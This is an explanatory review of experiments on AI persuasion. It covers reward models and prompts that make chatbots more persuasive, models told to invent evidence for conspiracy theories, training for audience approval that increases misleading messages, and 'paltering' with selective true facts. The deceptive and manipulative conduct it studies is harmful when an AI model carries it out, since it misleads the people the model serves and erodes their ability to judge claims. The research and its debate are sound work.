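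For two of Meta's open Llama models, the reward model added 2.3 points to a starting effect of 7.3, while imitation added 0.3, not clearly different from zero. In an earlier version of the paper, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that the reward model raised the smaller Llama from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o. Someone with little computing power could therefore build a strongly persuasive chatbot without going through a large company or its safeguards. The reward model added only 0.6 points on average to the companies' own models, possibly because those models produce more consistent drafts, which leaves less to choose from.

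In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model in three stages. The first used text from conspiracy websites, which stopped the model from refusing requests to be persuasive. The second used persuasive arguments. The third used pairs of arguments for the same claim, one of which had changed readers' minds more than the other. They then had 835 Americans read either a neutral text or texts tailored to their profiles, on ten issues such as whether to keep the penny. The second stage increased persuasion by 0.30 standard deviations over the first, while the third added only 0.03. Texts written by GPT-4 were no more persuasive than the neutral text.

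These results conflict less than they seem to. Imitating good arguments helped a model that had just learned from conspiracy websites, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues started with models that already had ordinary training in conversation. The third stage also changed the model only once, before anyone used it, while the reward model picked from new drafts at every turn. With about 167 people per group, an effect of 0.03 has a margin of error of roughly 0.2 either way, so the third stage may have helped too little for the experiment to detect. GPT-4's failure is harder to explain, because a single message from GPT-4.5 moved British participants by 6.9 points.

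Prompts mattered about as much as the reward model. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned one of eight prompts. The most successful, the "information prompt", was an instruction to lead with facts, evidence and research findings that the user was unlikely to know. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt, which named no technique. Two techniques from human campaigning did worse than the basic prompt: moral reframing, which connects a policy to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks questions and listens at length before arguing. Listeners may not believe that a chatbot cares about their answers, so this result doesn't show that the techniques fail when people use them.

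Personalisation added 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method of personalising added more than one point. Some other experiments have found larger effects from personalisation. The models in this study received the participant's starting opinion and their reasons for it, and in the later studies also facts such as age, education and party.

### Why more facts might persuade more

The information prompt's success led the team to look at information density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation. Prompts that produced more claims also moved opinions more, with a correlation of 0.77, although with only eight prompts the plausible range runs from 0.09 to 0.99. Each extra claim went with an extra 0.3 points of persuasion. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under the information prompt and fewer than 10 under the other prompts. Information density accounted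 for 44% of the differences in persuasive effect across all the chatbot versions tested, and for 75% among the companies' own models.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that information is a key mechanism of AI persuasion, and suggest that chatbots might outdo elite human persuaders because they can produce so much information so quickly. Their conclusion fits earlier research in which new information moved people's political views largely regardless of where they started.

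The experiment provides weaker evidence that facts made the chatbot more persuasive than that the information prompt did, because the team randomly assigned only the prompts. The information prompt also told the model to use analogies, correct misconceptions, cite experts and present everything "clearly and authoritatively", so participants may have responded partly to the appearance of expertise.

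The reward model's results also fit the explanation poorly. It added 1.15 claims per conversation to the open models. At 0.3 points per claim, that should produce a gain of about 0.35 points, but the gain was 2.3 points. Either the claims it favoured were much more persuasive than average or most of the gain came from something other than the number of claims. To settle this, researchers would have to vary the number of facts while holding the tone and the argument constant.

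### Checking 466,769 claims

GPT-4o extracted the claims, leaving out common knowledge. It had to write each claim so that it made sense alone, so "The scheme cut traffic by 15%" would also need the city and the year. The model that scored the claims for accuracy gave a short explanation and its sources for each score. The team counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50 out of 100.

On a sample of messages, the professional fact-checkers' claim counts correlated with the software's at 0.87, and their accuracy scores correlated about as strongly. A correlation shows only that people and software rank messages similarly, and it would be just as high if the software scored every message 10 points too low. The team also chose messages spread evenly from very inaccurate to very accurate, which tends to raise a correlation, and all of them came from the older GPT-4o. The method is therefore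 better for comparing the accuracy of chatbots than for measuring exactly how many of a chatbot's claims are false.

Overall, 81% of the claims counted as accurate, and the average score was 77. The figures for particular models and prompts varied widely.

| Change to the chatbot | Change in persuasive effect (points) | Change in share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of the older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
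| Reward model added to open models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Information prompt | +2.3 compared with the basic prompt | −16 for the newer GPT-4o, compared with all other prompts |
| Open models trained to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not clearly different from zero) | +4.9 |
| Ten times more computation, same post-training | +1.8 | Higher, by an amount that varied |

In the last two rows, imitation made the open models more accurate without making them less persuasive, and larger models with the same post-training were both more accurate and more persuasive. Developers can therefore sometimes make a model more persuasive without making it less accurate. Accuracy fell with particular methods of increasing persuasion, above all pressing a model for more facts. This is probably because a model can supply only a limited number of well-supported facts about a topic such as congestion charges,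 and adds doubtful ones after those run out.

Measured accuracy also varied between studies. Under the information prompt, 56% of GPT-4.5's claims were accurate in the second study and 72% in the third. That gap is as big as the effect of the prompt itself, so comparisons within one study are more reliable than any single percentage.

Newer models were not reliably more accurate. In the second study, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, while GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released over two years earlier, was about 13 percentage points more accurate. But the newest models in these experiments date from spring 2025, and companies have released much stronger ones since. A model that knows more might rely less on doubtful facts, as the results for larger open models suggest. It might also be less accurate if its developer rewards confident, detailed answers. The 2026 experiment by Dalmiere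 and colleagues doesn't help decide between these possibilities, because it used GPT-4 and a small Llama model from 2024.

### The most persuasive combination

An operator trying to be as persuasive as possible would combine every technique that works. To estimate the combined effect, Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations it predicted would be most persuasive, based on the chatbot's underlying model, prompt, training and personalisation. These conversations moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. Among participants who initially disagreed with the stance, the shift was about 26 points, compared with an average of 15.

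The most persuasive conversations also contained more claims, and a larger share of those claims was false:

- The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. That makes 5.6 × 0.160, or about 0.9 false claims.
- The most persuasive conversations contained 22.5 claims, of which 30.0% were inaccurate. That makes 22.5 × 0.300, or about 6.8 false claims.

The earlier version by Hackenburg and colleagues gives 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them false, or about 6.6 false claims. These estimates are approximate because the share of false claims may differ between long and short conversations. Accurate claims also increased, from about 4.7 to 15.8, but false ones grew more than twice as fast. If the council's chatbot held 10,000 conversations of the most persuasive kind, it would make about 68,000 false claims, compared with about 9,000 for an average chatbot.

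Giving people reasons and evidence is rational persuasion, the fairest kind, only if they can inspect the evidence and reject it. If a conversation with 22 claims lasted the average nine minutes, the resident would get a new claim about every 25 seconds. She could not check them at that rate, and nearly a third would be wrong.

### Whether the falsehoods do the persuading

Persuasive chatbots might be inaccurate because falsehoods persuade people, or just because they make so many claims. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," says David Rand, one of the researchers, in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Two results support his view.

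In the first test, participants talked to the larger Llama model, which was prompted to make up evidence whenever this would persuade better than the truth. Compared with the ordinary information prompt, this raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 percentage points. The persuasive effect fell by 0.7 points, a difference that could easily be chance. The test can't reveal much about how well lies persuade, because the two groups heard nearly the same proportion of falsehoods.

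The second result is more informative. Hackenburg and colleagues compared all the versions of the chatbot using an equation that, in simplified form, is

opinion change = a + b × (all claims) + c × (false claims).

In this equation, a true claim adds b points and a false one adds b + c, so c is the extra effect of a claim being false. The estimate of c was not clearly above zero in any of the studies. Among chatbots that made the same number of claims, those that made more false ones were no more persuasive.

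The false claims may still have contributed to persuasion. If c is close to zero, a false claim persuades about as well as a true one, so the 6.8 false claims in a highly persuasive conversation add to its effect even if they are a by-product of the method. Given this finding, honest operators who could replace each false claim with a true one would probably lose little or no persuasive power.

The by-product explanation also affects responsibility for errors. Now that these results are public, an operator who tells a model to pack its replies with facts but never checks them can hardly claim the errors were unforeseeable.

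### Chatbots arguing for candidates

Opinions about a policy may be easier to change than a choice between two well-known politicians. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots on voters before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. (They ran a fourth experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise some psychedelic drugs.) They randomly assigned each voter to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Unlike the British participants, these voters knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), a news service of the journal's publisher.

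The table gives the difference in voting intentions between people who talked to a candidate's chatbot and people who talked to the rival's.

| Election | Candidate | Difference in share intending to vote for the candidate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Kamala Harris | 3.1 |
| United States | Donald Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 |
| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 |
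| Poland, first round | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland, first round | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 |

Each comparison is with the rival's chatbot, so the figures combine one chatbot's push towards the candidate with the other's push away. Among Americans who talked to the Harris chatbot, the share intending to vote for her rose by 2.1 points after the conversation. The smaller American effects may reflect how much voters there had already heard about both candidates. In the US experiment, people who talked to their own candidate's chatbot also rated their likelihood of voting about 2 points higher than those who talked to the other side's. All these results measure stated intentions, not actual votes.

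Lin and colleagues say that dialogues with AI changed candidate preference more than traditional video advertising typically does. Roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later, according to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*.

Lin and colleagues also tested the role of facts by telling some of the models to avoid facts and evidence. In Canada, the ordinary Poilievre chatbot raised the share of people intending to vote for him by 7.2 points, while the version told to avoid facts raised it by only 2.5, which supports the idea that information persuades. But removing the facts made no clear difference to voting intentions for Carney, or for either candidate in Poland, so the pattern is less consistent than in the British experiments.

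Nature Asia reports that models arguing for the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, even though the researchers had told the models to be truthful. The political scientists Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, quoted by Nature Asia, think that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in what models "know". A model's training data may contain fewer well-sourced arguments for one side, and the model may fill the gap with errors. An automated fact-checker could share the same imbalance and rate one side's claims too harshly, so the reliability of a finding like this one depends on how closely the checker agrees with human judges from both sides.

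Whatever the cause, two campaigns could buy the same model, give it the same instructions to be truthful and end up spreading different amounts of false information. A rule that only requires operators to give such instructions would not prevent that.

### Training models to win an audience

Hackenburg and colleagues deliberately rewarded persuasion in an experiment. Companies and campaigns may end up rewarding it too, because they compete for customers, votes or attention. El and Zou (2025) simulated this competition in *Moloch's Bargain*. Two small open models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches for electronics from Amazon's product descriptions, campaign statements from real candidates' biographies, and social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people, who compared two messages at a time and chose one.

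They then trained the models on the results in two ways. The simpler method trained a model to imitate the messages that most of the audience preferred. The other method, called text feedback, also trained it to predict what each audience member thought of the two messages. A separate model, GPT-4o, compared each message with its source to check for misrepresentation and disinformation. The table shows the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus the 50% expected by chance.

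| Task | Model | Gain in wins (percentage points) | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six rows, even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, a trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone. A post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80, when the reported figure was at least 78.

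Some of the headline figures make the effect look larger than it is. El and Zou describe a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, which is Llama's increase from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches across the 1,024 products tested. They pair that rise with a 6.3% gain in sales, but the sales gain came from the simpler training method, under which misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%. Qwen's disinformation on social media nearly tripled, which is a much more substantial effect. But competition doesn't always reward falsehood, since Llama won more often on social media while producing less disinformation.

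The artificial audience is another limitation. When El and Zou showed real people 925 pairs of sales pitches, the participants preferred the trained Llama's pitch 56% of the time, so people seem to like what the artificial customers liked, at least in sales. But this test doesn't show that they preferred those pitches because of the false details, and El and Zou did not repeat it for elections or social media, where disinformation was more common.

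In both the simulation and the British experiments, researchers rewarded a model for winning people over, and false claims usually became more common even though nobody had rewarded falsehood. The effect was small in most cases. It would matter most to an operator who repeatedly trains on audience reactions, but neither team tested the effect of many rounds of such training.

### What checking claims one by one misses

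An automated fact-checker that looks at one claim at a time would give the slanted chatbot a perfect score. Every fact the chatbot gives is true, and the checker wouldn't detect that it left out the study of city-centre shops.

This affects remedies as well as measurement. Suppose the council adds a filter that blocks every false claim but still picks replies by how persuasive they are. The chatbot would stop inventing asthma figures, but it would still be rewarded for choosing only convenient facts. That would be an improvement, but the chatbot could still badly mislead residents while the council truthfully advertised it as 100% accurate.

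Fact-checking also misses invented stories. In the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, the storytelling prompt told the model to describe someone it had recently spoken to online. The model had spoken to no such person, so it had to invent one to follow the prompt. A web search cannot disprove a story about an unnamed nurse who came to support the congestion charge. Conversations full of such stories could therefore look fairly accurate because they contain few checkable claims.

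Vague praise is similarly hard to classify as misrepresentation. The simpler training method produced a pitch that did not mention silicone but described the watch case as "made from high-quality materials". El and Zou say this wording is not strictly false, but is closer to misrepresentation than the untrained model's pitch, which did not mention materials.

Counting claims also treats them all as equally important. If the chatbot gets the year of a traffic survey wrong, that counts the same as wrongly telling a carer that she is exempt from a charge, even though the second error may lead her to support a charge she will have to pay.

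Researchers could test for some of these problems by asking people factual questions after the conversation. If residents who talked to the slanted chatbot were more likely than the control group to believe that the charge had never hurt any shops, the conversation misled them, even though every sentence in it was true. Choosing the questions is difficult, because fact-checkers can usually agree on whether a charge cut traffic by 15% but may disagree about whether the chatbot should have mentioned the shops.

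## Experiments in which the system argues for falsehoods

Conspiracy theories are a better test than policy debates of whether truth helps a persuader. Most conspiracy theories are false and their defenders have little sound evidence, whereas an honest advocate can find true facts for either side of a contested policy such as a congestion charge. Conspiracy theories can also do damage. In 2020, a false theory that 5G phone masts were spreading the coronavirus led to scores of arson attacks in Europe and North America (Uko, *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, 2026).

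### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that answered with evidence tailored to what they said. A control group chatted with it about an unrelated topic. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% of its starting level, so someone who began at 80 out of 100 would fall to about 64. The effect lasted at least two months. This was surprising because, according to influential psychological accounts, such beliefs meet emotional needs and therefore resist evidence.

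In 2026 the journal *Science* published an expression of concern about the article, a notice that warns readers while the editors look into a problem. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the rules for screening participants differed between the article and the published code, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data that September. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people instead of 2,190, and the effect is still about 20%. In *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own.

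Other experiments had similar results. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US election. Conversations with an AI reduced their confidence in those claims, compared with an unrelated chat or a bare statement that the claim was wrong. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes a similar test after an attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, in which a debunking chatbot reduced belief by 0.38 standard deviations. After a second attempt two months later, people who had talked to the chatbot were half as likely to believe conspiracy theories about the new event.

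In *Just the Facts* (2026), Costello, Pennycook and Rand varied the chatbot to find out why it works. Only the version told to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument did clearly worse than the standard one. Another version kept its replies short, which cut claims per conversation from 26.2 to 17.7. It still reduced belief by 13.8 points, with no detectable loss of effect. Evidence seems to matter a lot, but past some point extra claims may add little.

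Evidence may matter less when an event is only days old and nobody knows much about it. In the assassination experiment, an analysis of the conversations suggested that the chatbot worked by encouraging critical thinking and caution as well as by rebutting claims.

There are now enough trials of this kind for a living review, which is updated as new trials appear. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* cites this review, *AI Trials Observatory*, which covers randomised trials of how generative AI affects the accuracy of people's beliefs.

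### Arguing for and against the same theories

In the debunking experiments, the evidence supported the chatbot's position. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the method works equally well when the chatbot argues for falsehoods. It reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned each to a model that argued either against the theory or for it ("bunking"). The conversation lasted until the participant had sent ten messages or chose to stop.

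Choosing participants who are unsure makes the comparison fair. Believers and sceptics differ in many ways, so if the system argued believers out of a theory and sceptics into one, the experiment couldn't separate the effect of a claim's truth from the effect of the audience. An automatic fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

In every experiment except the third, the prompt allowed the model to invent evidence for whichever side it argued. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, and the others used models as their companies supplied them.

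| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory (points) | Change in belief when arguing against it (points) | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
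| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

(The last column counts claims that scored below 40 out of 100 for accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues drew the line at 50, so their percentages are not directly comparable.)

In the first two experiments, the model moved people towards a theory about as far as it moved others away from one. The standard GPT-4o tried to argue for conspiracy theories in 97% of conversations, the same share as the version without safeguards. Safeguards were already uneven in November 2024, when FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) tested several companies' chatbots for *Just Asking Questions*. They asked about nine conspiracy theories, as a casually curious user might. The safeguards varied by product and by theory, and companies seemed to have worked hardest on racist theories and those about national traumas such as 9/11.

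Large changes in belief were more common when the model argued for the truth, which the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who talked to the debunking model moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who talked to the bunking model. Bunking persuaded many people that the theory might have some truth to it, while debunking led a smaller number to largely abandon it. Costello and colleagues noticed this only after seeing the data, but they found the same pattern in the fourth experiment.

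Models that made more false claims were not clearly more persuasive. Claude's claims for the theories were false about half as often as Gemini's, yet Claude persuaded people more. This is weak evidence because the models differ in many other ways, but it is consistent with the British finding that false claims persuade about as well as true ones.

Participants in the first experiment also rated the misleading model more highly. They gave its arguments 4.1 out of 5 for strength, compared with 3.8 for the debunking model, and found it more informative and less adversarial. They rated the two about equally unbiased. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, and slightly more after the misleading kind. (One pooled comparison in the same paper puts the debunking model ahead, which contradicts the ratings in the first two experiments and may be a labelling error.) The misleading model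 probably scored higher because people had picked theories they half believed, so it agreed with them while the debunking model had to contradict them. A developer who trained a chatbot on ratings like these would reward it for misleading users.

People who trusted AI more at the start changed their views more in both directions, and people who used it often changed theirs less. Political views, age and religion made no reliable difference.

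### Telling the model to use only accurate claims

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues removed the permission to invent evidence and told the standard GPT-4o to "always use accurate and truthful arguments". Debunking worked about as well as before, but bunking lost roughly two-thirds of its effect.

The effect fell from 11.9 points with the standard model to 4.6 for two reasons. In about 15% of the bunking conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory. It often began to set out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points. In the other 85%, the model argued for the theory as instructed but raised belief by only about 7.6 points, 64% of the standard model's effect. Combining the two gives 0.85 × 7.6 − 0.15 × 14.4, or about 4.3 points, close to the measured 4.6. Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely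 to the refusals. On these figures, though, weaker arguments explain somewhat more than half of it, since they reduced the effect from 11.9 points to about 7.6 and the refusals accounted for the rest.

This seems to conflict with the British experiments, in which permission to make things up did not help the persuader. The results probably differ because the topics do. Someone arguing about a policy can usually find true facts to use, so permission to lie adds little. No true fact comes close to proving that the Moon landing was a hoax, but an invented document can appear to. If this explanation is right, a rule against false claims hinders persuaders with a bad case much more than those with a good one, which is what a regulator would want.

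The rule still leaves a lot of room to mislead people. Even when the prompt allowed lying, most of GPT-4o's claims for the theories were not false. Costello and colleagues separately analyzed the quarter of bunking conversations with the most accurate claims. In the first two experiments, these conversations raised belief by 10.7 and 11.5 points, almost as much as the average. The model had selected suggestive facts and left out the context. The researchers call this paltering, the use of true statements to mislead. The council's slanted chatbot works the same way.

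The third experiment is also the least formal of the four. An earlier version of the paper, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, described all three of its experiments as pre-registered, meaning that the researchers had filed their plans in advance. In the later version, the researchers explain that they never filed a separate plan for the third experiment, which reused the second experiment's plan with a changed prompt, and they label its results exploratory. Chance is unlikely to explain so large an effect, but nobody has yet shown that the instruction works as well on other models.

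OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, behaved as if it already had such an instruction, although it had the same permission to lie as the others. It tried to promote the theory in only 21% of the conversations in which it was told to, argued against it in 62.5% and refused in nearly all the rest. Only 3.6% of its claims in those conversations were false, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points. A company can therefore build a capable model that won't readily argue for falsehoods. The other three companies had not, so an operator who wanted to spread them could have used one of those companies' models.

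### What people would post

Participants in the fourth experiment also wrote a social media post about the theory before and after their conversation, and each time said how likely they would be to share it. Five language models scored each post for whether it supported the theory. A post counted as shared if the participant put the likelihood above 50 out of 100.

In conversations where the model followed its instructions, debunking changed what participants would post about three times as much as bunking did. After debunking, the share who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would publish one against it rose by 22. Bunking by Claude and Grok each raised the share who would publish a supportive post by less than 9 points, and neither increase was clearly distinguishable from chance. Gemini's bunking made no clear difference. Costello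 and colleagues also report a ratio of 28 to 1 across all conversations, but that figure includes GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against the theories when told to promote them.

Bunking and debunking had changed beliefs by similar amounts, so a difference in belief does not explain the gap. Debunking made people less willing to spread a theory even when it hadn't changed their minds about it. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful when they might be passing on something false, since being caught harms their reputation.

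That is good news for what circulates online if people behave as they say they would. Nobody published anything in the experiment, because the researchers did not want to spread conspiracy theories. People who are cautious about what they post may also still act on a conspiracy theory, for example by setting fire to a phone mast or refusing a vaccine.

### Trust in an assistant that keeps being wrong

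Most people use the same assistant repeatedly, so they might learn to ignore one that misleads them. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this with psychology students at their university in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*

The students first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and stated how confident they were in each answer. The questions were hard, and the students got only about half right. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor", GPT-4.5, which argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. Depending on the student, the advisor was right on all, half or none of the first four questions. On the fifth it always disagreed with the student, and the researchers recorded whether the student switched to its answer. Students were told the correct answer after each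 conversation in the first experiment but not in the second.

In both experiments, students were very unsure of their answer to the fifth question, so some would have switched answers anyway. Jones and colleagues estimate the chance of this as (1 − c)/2, where c is the student's confidence. At the average confidence of 21%, this gives about 40%. A third experiment made the advisor's task harder by ending with the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The advisor argued for the wrong answer.

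| Last question | Told the correct answers along the way? | Switched to an advisor that had always been right | Switched to an advisor that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student very unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Student very unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Student confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Student confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

Students who got feedback learned to discount the bad advisor, though not completely. For those who got none, the advisor's record made no clear difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. Trust started high and fell when students saw errors, whereas the researchers had expected it to start low and grow.

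Students who got feedback could tell afterwards that the bad advisor had often been wrong, but not why. They rated honest error and deliberate deception as almost equally likely explanations, although the researchers had told the model to argue for the wrong answers.

Ordinary life mostly resembles the experiments without feedback. A resident who hears from the council's chatbot that a charge cut traffic by 15% elsewhere will probably never find out whether that is true, so if it is false, she can't learn from the error to distrust the chatbot. The study's conversations were short, averaging little over a minute in the first experiment, and the students lost nothing by being wrong. People deciding about their own money or health might check more carefully.

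Whether truth helped the advisor depended on how much students already knew, or thought they knew. Students were unsure about the last question of the first experiment, and the advisor persuaded them 76% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 82% when it argued for the wrong one, a difference that may be due to chance. They were confident about the opening question. When the advisor disagreed with them on that question, it persuaded them 84% of the time with the right answer and 57% with the wrong one, in the first two experiments combined. Costello and colleagues recruited only people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory, which may be why they found no advantage for truth on average. People who firmly reject a conspiracy theory might be much harder to mislead.

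In a fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared GPT-4.5 with human advisors. Participants took GPT-4.5's advice 83% of the time and the humans' 65%. The humans' success rate fell from 59% when they argued for true answers to 34% when they argued for false ones, while GPT-4.5's fell only from 81% to 71%. (These four rates must cover a different set of conversations from the overall figures, since both overall figures are higher than either of their parts.) People seem to find it hard to argue coherently for a wrong answer, and GPT-4.5 had much less trouble. If so, a listener who relies on hesitation and muddle as signs of a bad argument will do worse with an AI than with a person.

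### Correcting people after misleading them

Both teams misled people on purpose and planned to correct the misinformation afterward. Costello and colleagues told participants beforehand that information in the study might be inaccurate, and didn't hide that they would be talking to an AI. After the bunking conversation, participants read a notice that the AI may have used false or invented information. They then had a second conversation with a new instance of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript and instructions to rebut each false claim.

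The correction worked well on the measure the researchers used. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points after the correction and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. The second experiment gave a similar result. One participant began 49% confident that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour, was 99% confident after GPT-4o had argued for it, and ended at 10%.

Corrections do not always work so well. Chan and Albarracín's review of 75 studies put the average effect of correcting false beliefs about science at only 0.11 standard deviations, not clearly different from zero, though *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Butler, DeGutis and colleagues, 2025) disputes that review. A conversation that answers each false claim probably works better than the usual notice. The experiment with Republicans supports this, since talking with the AI did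 more than a bare statement that the claim was wrong. A researcher who misled people and then sent them only a short disclaimer would have less reason to think the harm was undone.

Some effects may persist even in the careful version. Bunking also raised belief in conspiracy theories that the conversation had not mentioned, but the final rating covered only the theory discussed. The second model was told to rebut false claims, which might not undo an impression created by true but selective ones. Participants may also have given a low final rating partly because the researchers had just told them that the AI had misled them.

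These experiments are easier to defend than the council's slanted chatbot because participants agreed to take part in a study knowing they might hear false information. Residents using a help service have not agreed to that. But the participants' consent was general, like that of the smoker who tells an app to use any trick it likes. Someone who accepts that a study may contain inaccuracies has not clearly agreed to let an AI try hard to convince them that their government is poisoning them. The students in the trust experiments had less at stake. Their consent form mentioned deception, the researchers gave them all the correct answers at the end, and a student who still held a wrong belief about a physics puzzle would come to little harm.

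Harmless falsehoods can't fully replace harmful ones in research, though. Costello and colleagues found that a widely used model's safeguards did almost nothing to stop it promoting conspiracy theories, and that adding one instruction helped a great deal. Experiments with physics puzzles would not have revealed either finding. On balance, the experiments seem justified because participants were promptly corrected and the results have practical value.

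The duty to correct participants also prevents researchers from measuring how long a harmful false belief would last uncorrected. Costello, Pennycook and Rand could wait two months to see whether debunking lasted, because they wanted it to last. It would be unethical to leave people believing a harmful falsehood for that long, so the experiments show only how far a lying chatbot can move people within minutes.

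## Experiments comparing AI with skilled human persuaders

Participants in the last experiment by Jones and colleagues took GPT-4.5's advice more often than a human advisor's. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven earlier studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that compared messages or conversations by an LLM with human ones. LLMs and humans were about equally persuasive on average, with a difference of 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09).

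The studies' results varied a lot, and chance explains only about a quarter of that variation. Hölbling and colleagues examined whether the model, the topic, and the use of a conversation or a single message could explain the differences. None of these factors made a clear difference alone, but together they accounted for 82% of the variation between studies. In the combined analysis, AI did better in conversations than in single messages, by about half a standard deviation, and better on health than on politics.

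Half a standard deviation would be a big effect, but the analysis estimates six numbers from only twelve results, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may be fitting noise. The format also varied with the model. All the GPT-3 results came from single messages and all the Claude results from conversations. Researchers had tested GPT-4 in both formats, but its conversations were about politics and its single messages were about health, so the effects of format and topic are very hard to separate. The combined analysis also ranks GPT-3 above GPT-4, which is a reason to distrust it.

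An average for "human persuaders" also depends on who the humans were. One of the seven studies was an early version of Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Its human persuaders were online workers offered a cash bonus. They tried to steer quiz takers towards right or wrong answers, and AI was better at both. This is weak evidence of how AI would compare with someone who persuades people for a living.

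### Laypeople, debaters and canvassers

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, held between October 2025 and May 2026. The researchers recruited the best human persuaders they could find and paid them well. Several of the researchers had also run the earlier British experiments on policy opinions.

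In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy position, such as raising the state pension age, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI. The AI persuaders included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, all using the information prompt that had worked best before.

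The human persuaders came from four groups. The first was a representative sample of British online workers. The second was roughly the top tenth of 1,154 such workers, selected through a three-week tournament of 9,475 conversations. The third was 56 competitive debaters, all at least semi-finalists in a major international competition and four of them world champions. They chose the ten policy positions and had about eight hours of paid research time. The fourth was 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers and earned £140 an hour. All but the first group competed for a top prize of £1,000.

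| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Choosing the best online workers improved the human result by 2.5 points, so some people are more persuasive than others. But even the best human, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI in the first two experiments. The AI was also more persuasive on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points.

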